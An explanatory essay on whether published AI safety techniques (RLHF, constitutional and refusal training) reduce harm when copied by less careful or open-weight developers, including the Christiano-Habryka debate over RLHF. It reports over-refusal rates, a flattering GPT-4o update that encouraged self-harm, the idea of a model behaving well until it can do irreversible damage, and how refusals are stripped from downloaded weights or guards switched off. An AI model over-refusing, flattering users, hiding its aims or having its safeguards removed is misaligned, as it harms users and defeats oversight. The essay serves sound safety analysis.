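# Do published AI safety techniques reduce harm when less careful developers and open-weight models adopt them?

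## Which safety techniques are published and how others obtain them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets through training. Reliability techniques are training or filtering methods that make a model do what its developer intends more consistently, including declining harmful requests. Since 2022, several leading laboratories have published such techniques in detail, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. Any other developer can read the papers and copy the methods.

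Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it prompts. These models are called closed, or hosted. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Several protections for hosted models have no equivalent once someone has downloaded the weights.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts the next fragment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the open-weight gpt-oss-120b took trillions of fragments and 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The finished model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so anyone who downloads it gets the result of that computing for very little money.

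A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this gap by training the model a little further to imitate good answers to prompts that the developer has collected. In the last stage, preference or reinforcement training, the model writes its own answers. People, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs can score them, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this stage to improve ability as well as safety. For example, OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason and use tools in much the same way.

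### RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its scores from a model of what people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe by which OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts, most of the work being plain imitation.
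2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model then answered 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

An invented example shows what the ranking data looks like. The prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Answer A gives five concrete ideas; answer B gives two and trails off. A contractor puts A above B, and the stored record is the prompt, both answers and that verdict. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

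$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5, the difference of 2 amounts to a prediction that a labeller would choose A about 88% of the time. The last step also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, because a model that chases the score too hard starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

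RLHF teaches a model whatever the labellers' rankings reward, whether or not that is safe. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A developer can therefore adopt RLHF in full and end up with a model that is more obedient but no more inclined to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the explicit safety training that Meta added. It starts with adversarial prompts paired with safe answers, then uses a reward model trained specifically on safety, and ends with context distillation, in which the model answers with a hidden instruction to be responsible and then trains on those answers with the instruction removed.

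Some variants need fewer resources. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) lists direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3. This method trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

### Constitutional training

Human labels are slow to collect, and people must read a lot of unpleasant text to produce them. Constitutional training replaces much of that labour with a written list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed it at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would answer almost anything.

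In the supervised phase, the researchers gave this model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, they ask for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app, which the researchers made up. They then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hack. The training example contains only the original question and the rewritten answer. Anthropic ran this process on 182,831 prompts, with four rounds of criticism and revision for each, drawing at random from 16 principles.

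The reinforcement phase works like RLHF, except that a model rather than people labels answers for harmlessness. The model being trained writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a second model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probability it assigns to each answer becomes the training label. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on both, and then continued as in RLHF. The method therefore still needs human labels for helpfulness.

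Besides saving labour, Bai and colleagues wanted to make Anthropic's assistants less evasive. Earlier assistants often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Models with constitutional training mostly explained their objections instead, but with too much training they became preachy and padded their replies with stock reassurance.

### Refusal training

Refusal training uses examples, which can be very simple, to teach a model to decline specified kinds of request. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a public Anthropic collection of hostile prompts, rephrased them as instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. For example, they turned a question about how to break into a house into an instruction to write a step-by-step guide, and paired it with a refusal.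 They mixed between 100 and 2,000 such pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make the models considerably safer on their tests.

Too many safety examples caused over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as how to kill weeds, because it resembles a harmful one. The usual remedy is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a generator turns each harmful prompt into two similar ones, a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a harmless request to answer. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts cut that to 30–51%. But even with the better of two ways of choosing the harmful prompts, the success rate of real attacks on one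 benchmark rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. A developer who copies the refusals but skips the look-alikes gets a model that refuses more harmless requests.

OpenAI has since moved away from the plain refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed that o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound at a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information, because it had learned to judge requests by how they sounded. The replacement method, used to train GPT-5, instead gives each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and sets the reward to $r = h \cdot s$. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The literature review in *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift in the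 research community towards refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

RLHF, constitutional training and refusal training produce model-level safeguards, meaning safe behaviour trained into the weights. Hosted models usually also have system-level safeguards, which are filters, monitoring and account controls that the developer runs alongside the model.

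| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens on download |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text kept out of pretraining data | Weights, as missing knowledge | Travels |
| RLHF with safety data, constitutional training, refusal training | Weights | Travels, but further training can remove it |
| Guard model that screens prompts and answers | Separate program | Travels if the developer ships it and the downloader runs it |
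| Misuse monitoring, identity checks, rate limits, bans | Developer's servers | Stays behind |
| Central repair or withdrawal of a faulty model | Developer's servers | Stays behind |

The last row is easy to underrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that nobody can recall and that had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. When OpenAI released that model, it acknowledged that it could not recall it and warned that some businesses would need to add their own safeguards to match its hosted products. It also called the model's documentation a "model card" rather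 than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

Guard models fall between the two categories. Anyone who has the weights can choose not to run the guard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still recommends shipping one because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated abusers and gives downstream companies a starting point. This benefits people who already want to be careful. A guard also costs money to run. According to Stamos, OpenAI devotes up to 16% of the computing that serves its users to a safety model that checks traffic in real time.

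Trained-in refusals are weaker than they may appear from the table. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both closed and open-weight models can have them, but they are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

### Five routes from one developer to another

1. A paper carries the recipe: the order of the steps, the formulas, the amounts of data. It also carries the dead ends, which can be worth as much. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward model overfitted when they treated every comparison as a separate data point, and that grouping all the comparisons for one prompt fixed the problem. A reader saves those weeks, but still has to find the labellers, the data and the computing.
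2. A dataset carries the examples themselves, along with the judgement of whoever made them. Bianchi and colleagues did not have to invent hostile questions: they took Anthropic's and had GPT-3.5 reword them as instructions. They threw out the accompanying answers, which were too generic and lacked reasonable refusals.
3. A code library carries something that runs. Anthropic put the prompts and principles for constitutional training in a public repository. Meta's open tools include Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to smuggle instructions into a prompt, and Code Shield, which filters insecure code. Code spares a developer the engineering and can do nothing for one who leaves it switched off.
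4. Released weights carry the finished behaviour. A company that builds on Llama 2 or gpt-oss starts with a model that already refuses, without having to understand how. It gets the model's abilities in the same file. Its own fine-tuning may wear the refusals down, even when it has no such intention.
5. Outputs of another model carry behaviour with no explanation attached. Training one model on the outputs of another is distillation, and the safety-tuned models of Bianchi and colleagues learned to refuse from text that GPT-3.5 wrote. It also happens by accident. Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals, as the same researchers point out.

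A laboratory can choose whether to release a paper, a dataset, code or weights, but once it sells a product, others can train their own models on the product's outputs (distillation). Some of a safety technique's effect can therefore spread even if the laboratory never describes the technique.

Proprietary developers also frequently adopt techniques and risk practices that began in open-weight models, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

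### Fast followers and less careful developers

A fast follower is a developer that reaches capabilities similar to the leaders' within months, largely with methods others have shown to work. Readers can check the lag from release dates and benchmark scores, and the methods from the developer's technical reports. Casper and colleagues, using estimates from 2024 and 2025, put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. That figure is only a rough guide to fast followers, because some of them keep their weights closed and the open-weight gpt-oss came from one of the leaders.

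A less careful developer tests less, discloses less or ships weaker safeguards than other developers of similarly capable models. The term describes conduct, not motive. Outsiders can check whether the developer publishes safety test results with the release, whether the model refuses requests that rival models refuse, whether the hosted version has any filters, and whether the developer fixes faults that others report.

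Nationality and licence are poor substitutes for these signs. Z.AI is a Chinese company that publishes its weights. By its own account, which Tse and colleagues repeat in a document that Z.AI co-wrote, it first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model and released the full weights only after safety evaluations. A closed Western company that sells access with little testing and no monitoring is a less careful developer by this definition. Keeping weights private also does not guarantee that safeguards stay in place, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override them.

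Public evidence probably makes open developers look worse, compared with closed ones, than they are. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, but carelessness behind a hosted service may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, so counts of unsafe models based on public tests will tend to miss the closed ones.

When a leading laboratory publishes a reliability technique and a less careful developer picks it up by one of the five routes, the net effect on harm depends partly on counterfactual adoption, which is how much more likely the developer is to use the technique because it was published. It also depends on whether the safeguard still works when the people most likely to do harm use the model, which is doubtful for open-weight models because those people can alter the weights. Finally, the safety benefit has to outweigh capability spillover, the added usefulness or power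 that the technique gives the model for good and bad users alike.

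## Why the benefit might lie with the less careful developers

A laboratory that publishes a reliability technique usually uses it already, so any benefit of publication comes mainly from other developers adopting it. Careful developers would apply the technique properly, but they would probably have found or built something similar without the paper. A less careful developer might have shipped a model with no such safeguard, and adding even a patchy one to that model could prevent more harm than slightly improving the safeguards on a careful developer's model.

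### The harm-avoided calculation

For one developer over a fixed period, such as a year, the argument comes to

$$H = N \times \Delta p \times e \times s$$

where $H$ is the harm avoided, measured in harmful requests that the model no longer fulfils, and

- $N$ is the number of harmful requests the developer's models receive,
- $\Delta p$ is counterfactual adoption, the chance of adoption that publication adds,
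- $e$ is the share of harm the safeguard prevents where it is running,
- $s$ is the share of use in which the safeguard is still in place.

In this example with invented numbers, each developer receives a million harmful requests a year, and the safeguard stops half of them wherever it runs.

| Developer | Added chance of adoption | Share of use with safeguard in place | Harmful requests stopped because of publication |
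|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Careful follower | 0.1 | 95% | 47,500 |
| Less careful follower | 0.6 | 70% | 210,000 |

Publication does over four times as much good at the less careful follower as at the careful one, even though the safeguard is missing from 30% of the less careful company's use. The benefit at the two companies would be equal if the less careful one received only about 226,000 harmful requests, or if the safeguard remained in place in only 16% of its use.

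The added chance of adoption is the less certain number, because nobody can directly observe what a developer would have done without publication. Suppose the less careful developer had a 66% chance of adopting the technique anyway, and publication raised that to 80%. The added chance is then 0.14, and the harm avoided falls to 49,000 requests, about the same as at the careful follower. Publication may also only bring adoption forward. If the developer would have added the same safeguard six months later, the benefit is only the requests blocked in those six months.

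The formula also treats all requests as equally harmful and assumes that the people who send the worst ones are no more likely than anyone else to remove the safeguard. This assumption is generous for open-weight models. If half the harm came from a small group who kept the safeguard in only 10% of their use, the harm-weighted value of $s$ would drop from 70% to about 40%, and the less careful follower's 210,000 would shrink to the equivalent of 120,000.

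### Whether a less careful developer would use it

Followers can be expected to do little safety research of their own, for economic reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, applies a standard argument about research to AI safety, that companies will probably do too little because the costs are fixed and come early, while the results spill over to firms that did not pay for them. Once a technique is published, a developer that would never have paid for a safety research team can copy it without paying to discover it.

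Competition may also push safety spending down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several models of this. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In a more recent one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. There is some behavioural evidence too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were lagging were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

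These findings make it more plausible that a follower starts with weak safeguards, but less plausible that it would adopt published ones. A company that skips safety work because it is behind and in a hurry may skip a published technique for the same reason, since it would still have to collect data, run the training and test the result. The experiment was also a game, and its participants had no customers or regulators to worry about.

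Publication probably raises the chance of adoption most for developers somewhere in the middle, who would use a safeguard if it were cheap but would not invent one. A developer that does not care at all might go from a 2% chance of adoption to 5%, which in the example above would stop only 10,500 requests. Both kinds of developer are "less careful," but the argument is much stronger for those in the middle.

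The benefit also depends on the type of harm. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) observes that markets supply safety well when the customer bears an obvious and immediate risk. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties or is hard to measure. A chatbot that insults its users loses them, so its developer has a reason to fix it even without published research. That incentive is weaker when a chatbot helps write fraudulent emails, because the victims may never have used it. Publishing safety techniques could therefore make more difference to how developers handle fraud, but developers also have less reason to adopt those techniques.

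### Differential technological development

The argument is a special case of an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that someone would almost always evade a ban on a commercially valuable technology, but that people could still influence how fast and in what order technologies developed. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

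Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They noted that it works only if someone can anticipate what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, one of those researchers, later distinguished several ways in which one technology can make another less dangerous. Safety technologies modify the risky thing itself, as carbon capture does to a power station. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky thing, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. Under this scheme, refusal training is a safety technology because it changes the model. Better fraud detection at a bank would be a defensive technology, and it would work just as well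 against a model whose refusals someone had removed. This is a big advantage for harms from downloadable models, because the value of $s$ no longer matters.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the safer technology acts directly on the problem and spreads easily, and to work badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. By this standard, refusal training aimed at one kind of request is a fairly good candidate, but RLHF is a poor one because it can teach a model almost anything that labellers reward.

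He also gives a warning from the history of nuclear weapons. From the 1960s the United States required locks that prevented anyone from using a weapon without a code. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. This would formally count as adoption, but $s$ in the calculation would be close to zero.

One laboratory can also make the decision to publish on behalf of everybody. Sandberg discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take an irreversible step, each judges it slightly differently, and someone is likely to take it even when it is a mistake. The same logic helps when the step is a good one, since only one laboratory has to be willing. In the case of publishing a safety technique, it helps only if publication does more good than harm, which is disputed.

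Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones in advance. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen recommends re-evaluating such judgements regularly and getting them from independent people. Like many others, he thinks some AI alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

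Bostrom's paper treated developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them and gained an advantage over potential enemies. This bears on reliability techniques in particular. If such a technique makes models more useful for good and bad purposes alike, a careful laboratory can at least stay ahead by keeping it private, but publishing it helps everyone catch up.

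### Karnofsky's case for sharing with incautious actors

Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to AI companies. He compared developing very powerful AI to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to be ahead but a single mine can kill them all. In this picture, a cautious company cannot make the world safe just by being careful itself, because a less cautious rival can still set off a mine. One way the company can influence its rival is to give it better methods.

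Karnofsky wanted companies to share some information widely, including safety techniques that have worked well. Demonstrations of how powerful new systems are might need a smaller audience, because they could spur incautious companies to race harder. He thought companies should keep other things secret, such as code that would let a thief deploy the system. He accepted that these categories blur, since the same insight may help people both build a system and make it safer. He advised companies to start practising these decisions early instead of following a rule to publish everything or nothing.

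The case for sharing a safety technique gets stronger as the technique becomes less burdensome to use, but developers may still not adopt it. Karnofsky imagined that safe systems took only 10% more effort than dangerous ones and still found the situation worrying, because so many developers might not bother. The extra burden of safety is sometimes called a "safety tax", and publishing a technique can reduce it but doesn't require anyone to take it on.

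There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Karnofsky's argument to refusal training. He was mainly concerned with AI systems that develop dangerous aims of their own, whereas refusal training mostly deals with people who ask for harmful help. He also warned that making a system safe enough to sell could take quite different work from making it robustly safe. A follower that copies only the first kind may believe its safety work is done. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Anthropic publishes safety techniques, so he has a stake in the question, though this does not affect the logic of his argument.

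### Capability externalities

The calculation so far assumes that a technique changes only how often a model complies with harmful requests. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety researchers too often make this assumption. They call capability spillover "capabilities externalities".

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two new models that both score better than an existing one on a safety measure. The first is otherwise no more capable, while the second scores better because it is more capable all round. Only the first clearly improves safety, because greater ability can help people do damage as well as avoid accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and general ability, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They suggest that the more cautious researchers look for methods with almost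 no effect on general ability.

Training on human preferences is one of their examples of a goal that fails this test. People prefer cleverer assistants, so a model trained to satisfy them on tasks such as summarising and writing code will tend to become cleverer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended it against the charge that it mainly sped up commercial AI.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. It combined twelve capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models and compared the resulting ranking with the models' rankings on safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers by criteria designed to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability benchmarks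 had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference scores looked much like two more capability tests. Because the comparison is between different models, and larger models tend to do better at everything, it does not show how much capability RLHF adds to any one model. It does show that a developer can report progress on "alignment" without having made anything safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice creates a problem for the argument about less careful developers, because the techniques they like best make a model safer without making it more useful, and a company in a hurry has the least reason to adopt those. A technique that also makes the product better will spread quickly. The techniques whose publication most increases adoption may therefore tend to be the ones that also most improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest making safety features less expensive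 and reducing the performance lost to them, so that future developers include more of these features.

They also consider the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. In 2022 they answered that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, so false confidence was a problem for later. Four years later, followers can copy much of the published safety work, so the objection deserves more weight than they gave it.

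### Adding spillover to the calculation

Spillover can be added by counting the harmful requests that a developer's model completes, instead of the ones it stops. If the developer adopts the safeguard with probability $p$, and use grows by a fraction $g$, the expected number is

$$C = N \times (1+g) \times (1 - p \times e \times s)$$

Suppose that publication raises the less careful follower's chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.8, again with $e$ at 50% and $s$ at 70%. The follower completes 930,000 harmful requests without publication and 720,000 with it if use doesn't grow, the same reduction of 210,000 as before. But if the published methods also make its models better behaved and more pleasant to use, and use of every kind rises by 30% as a result, it completes 936,000, which is 6,000 more than without publication.

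The benefit would disappear if use grew by about 29%. Less growth would be enough if each request also caused more harm. For example, if use grew by 15% and each completed answer became 12% more useful to someone trying to do harm, almost none of the benefit would remain.

Publication improves careful developers' safeguards only slightly, so a small increase in use can cancel the benefit. If publication raised a careful developer's chance of adopting a safeguard from 0.85 to 0.95, and the safeguard covered 95% of use, a 9% increase in use would be enough. This supports the original claim that publication can do the most good among less careful developers. It also means that the same paper could reduce harm at a careless company and increase it at a careful one.

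The 29% figure assumes that use grows whether or not the developer adopts the safeguard. This would happen if a company used the parts of a paper that make a model follow instructions but left out the safety data, as the RLHF recipe allows. If use grew only when the developer adopted the safeguard, a model with the safeguard would receive 1.3 million harmful requests and complete 845,000 of them, fewer than the million it would complete without the safeguard. Adoption would do harm only if use grew by at least 54%. A technique is therefore safer to publish if nobody can get the usefulness without the safeguard.

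### Where the new users come from

Growth of 30% looks alarming partly because the calculation treats the extra 300,000 harmful requests as new. Many of them may come from people who left another model, which would have completed some of the same requests. The follower in the example completes 72% of the requests it receives, averaged over the chance that it adopts the safeguard, so it completes 216,000 of the extra requests. If those people did switch models, the right comparison is between that number and the number their old model would have completed.

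| What the new users would have done otherwise | Requests completed there | Net effect of publication on completed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Not used any model | 0 | 6,000 more |
| Used a tightly guarded model that completes 10% | 30,000 | 24,000 fewer |
| Used a model that completes 72% | 216,000 | 210,000 fewer |
| Used a model with no safeguards | 300,000 | 294,000 fewer |

Even if all the new users came from a model that refused nine harmful requests in ten, publication would still slightly reduce harm in this example. Spillover does the most damage when it brings in people who would not otherwise have used AI for harm, or when it gives existing users a more capable tool. It does the least damage when developers are competing for the same users. A technique that draws people away from models with no safeguards could even reduce harm by more than the simple formula gives.

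### What would settle the matter

The signs of these results depend on a few quantities that researchers can estimate, with varying difficulty:

- How many harmful requests each developer's models receive, and how serious they are. Companies with hosted models can count their own, but nobody can do this for models that people run on their own computers.
- How much publication changes adoption. Developers' technical reports can reveal which published methods they used and how soon. They cannot reveal what the same developers would have done otherwise, so the added chance will always involve some guesswork.
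- How much harm the safeguard prevents when it is in place. The cleanest test compares the same model with and without it, using harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because over-refusal can drive people to less guarded models.
- How often the safeguard is still in place among the people most likely to cause serious harm. The average over all users is a poor guide if a small group strips the safeguard and causes most of the damage.
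- How much the technique adds to use and to the damage a model can help someone do, and whether a developer can get these gains while leaving out the safety training.
- What the new users would have used instead. Surveys and usage data can help with ordinary customers, but people with harmful plans are unlikely to answer truthfully.

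## The dispute over publishing RLHF

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in that calculation, but two well-informed people have publicly argued about some of them in the case of RLHF. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he had worked on the technique and why he thought the work had done more good than harm. He posted this on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disputed it in the comments. Christiano was defending his own work, and Habryka had been arguing against such work for two years. Nearly all their figures are guesses, but the exchange is worth following for its reasoning.

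### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that researchers would turn to the problems it leaves unsolved. For example, people can misjudge an answer, and a capable AI might behave well only until it has the chance to do irreversible damage. His colleagues finished a first version for language models in 2019, and a later team applied it to OpenAI's products. Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, described that later project.

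He saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards harder work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is hard to interest people in the failures of a method that nobody has built. More ambitious proposals also reuse RLHF's main component, a reward learned from costly human judgement. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.

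One objection to publishing RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano replied that RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with obvious problems. He expected it to matter more later, but thought other developers would have built it by then anyway. He also thought safety researchers had contributed little to overall progress in AI, because there were few of them and they did not focus much on speeding it up.

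In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two guesses agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only one person's contribution, so they are little help in estimating how much RLHF as a whole sped up AI progress.

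Christiano was more critical of his own plan in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. The methods he hoped would follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3, and he had underestimated the size of model they needed by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for other people to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work on smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It greatly weakens the case that RLHF was needed when it was developed, because starting early is worth less if the next stage has to wait for bigger models anyway.

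### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF could backfire even for someone who wants AI to develop slowly. Pretrained models can do more than they readily show, so if nobody trains them to be helpful, people underestimate them and invest less, and progress slows for a while. Meanwhile the unused ability, called an overhang, builds up. Once somebody works out how to use it, AI improves abruptly and investment surges. Christiano expected this later rush to cancel most of the benefit of the earlier delay.

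If avoiding RLHF delayed the surge of interest in AI by 20 weeks, and faster growth afterwards recovered 80% of that delay, powerful AI would arrive only 4 weeks later. These numbers are invented for illustration, but in this example there would be 16 fewer weeks between the surge of interest and the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano cared about that interval because he thought researchers would do most of the effective safety work when they could study systems that were close to being dangerous.

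One commenter asked why people shouldn't simply agree not to rush, and why nearly dangerous AI would help alignment researchers more than reckless people. The commenter pointed out that humans had already worked out how to build nuclear weapons, but not how to align AI. Christiano answered that he expected AI research assistants to speed up risk and alignment about equally, "roughly a wash", but that having realistic systems to study was still extremely important. He added that he was not proposing to advance AI on purpose, only saying that useful alignment work with modest capability benefits has smaller downsides than it seems to.

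The argument depends heavily on how much of the delay the later rush recovers, and Christiano gave no evidence that the rush would recover most of it. If the figure in the example were 30%, powerful AI would arrive 14 weeks later and the interval would shrink by only 6 weeks. The argument also gives little weight to what people might do with the extra time. Christiano thought a week's delay was worth little in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risks. It would be worth more to a large safety field, or to a government that was about to regulate.

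### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka found it baffling that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to revenue just after ChatGPT's success. In his view, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and accounted for most of that success. He guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment. He also doubted that other companies had been about to do the same thing. More than a year had passed since GPT-3, and the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

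Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to the product. OpenAI had built it as a conversational assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for programmers, and it was easy to try. The public had not noticed how far language models had come, so ChatGPT went viral. He thought GPT-4 would probably have had the same effect if ChatGPT had not. He could understand people calling the release a "really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he would not treat it as having caused $10 billion of investment that would otherwise never have happened.

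To show that his figure was reasonable, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. That came to $50–125 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20%. Another commenter thought the totals were too high, arguing that if four big technology companies each spent $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, at companies with 100,000–200,000 employees in total.

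Christiano's first objection was that this style of accounting would hand out similar sums to OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, good chips and so on, until they came to far more than all the variation there was to explain. He then corrected himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects do not:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

If a hundred independent causes each moved investment up or down by $10 billion, their combined effect would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$ billion dollars. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect without being especially important.

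Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he readily accepted that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. They still disagreed about what that meant for the arrival of powerful AI.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Chat format, easy access, public surprise | RLHF |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
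| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small, no figure given | At least half |

Habryka's estimate was higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards very powerful AI, so each dollar would speed up its development three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had hugely affected the race between companies.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about RLHF's effect than about ChatGPT's. Attributing half of Habryka's 8–16 weeks to RLHF gives 4–8 weeks. If Christiano had put RLHF's share at a tenth, his figure for RLHF would have been between one and three days.

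### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Comparing two of OpenAI's models gave a rough check on what RLHF added. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT. Christiano said the head-to-head comparisons he had seen showed real but modest gains.

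Users in the discussion disagreed. One who worked with OpenAI's models most days had noticed a large improvement with 002 and a much less obvious one with 003. Another had run several informal Turing tests on 002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. A third suspected ChatGPT was more coherent because it could take more of the conversation into account, which is unrelated to RLHF.

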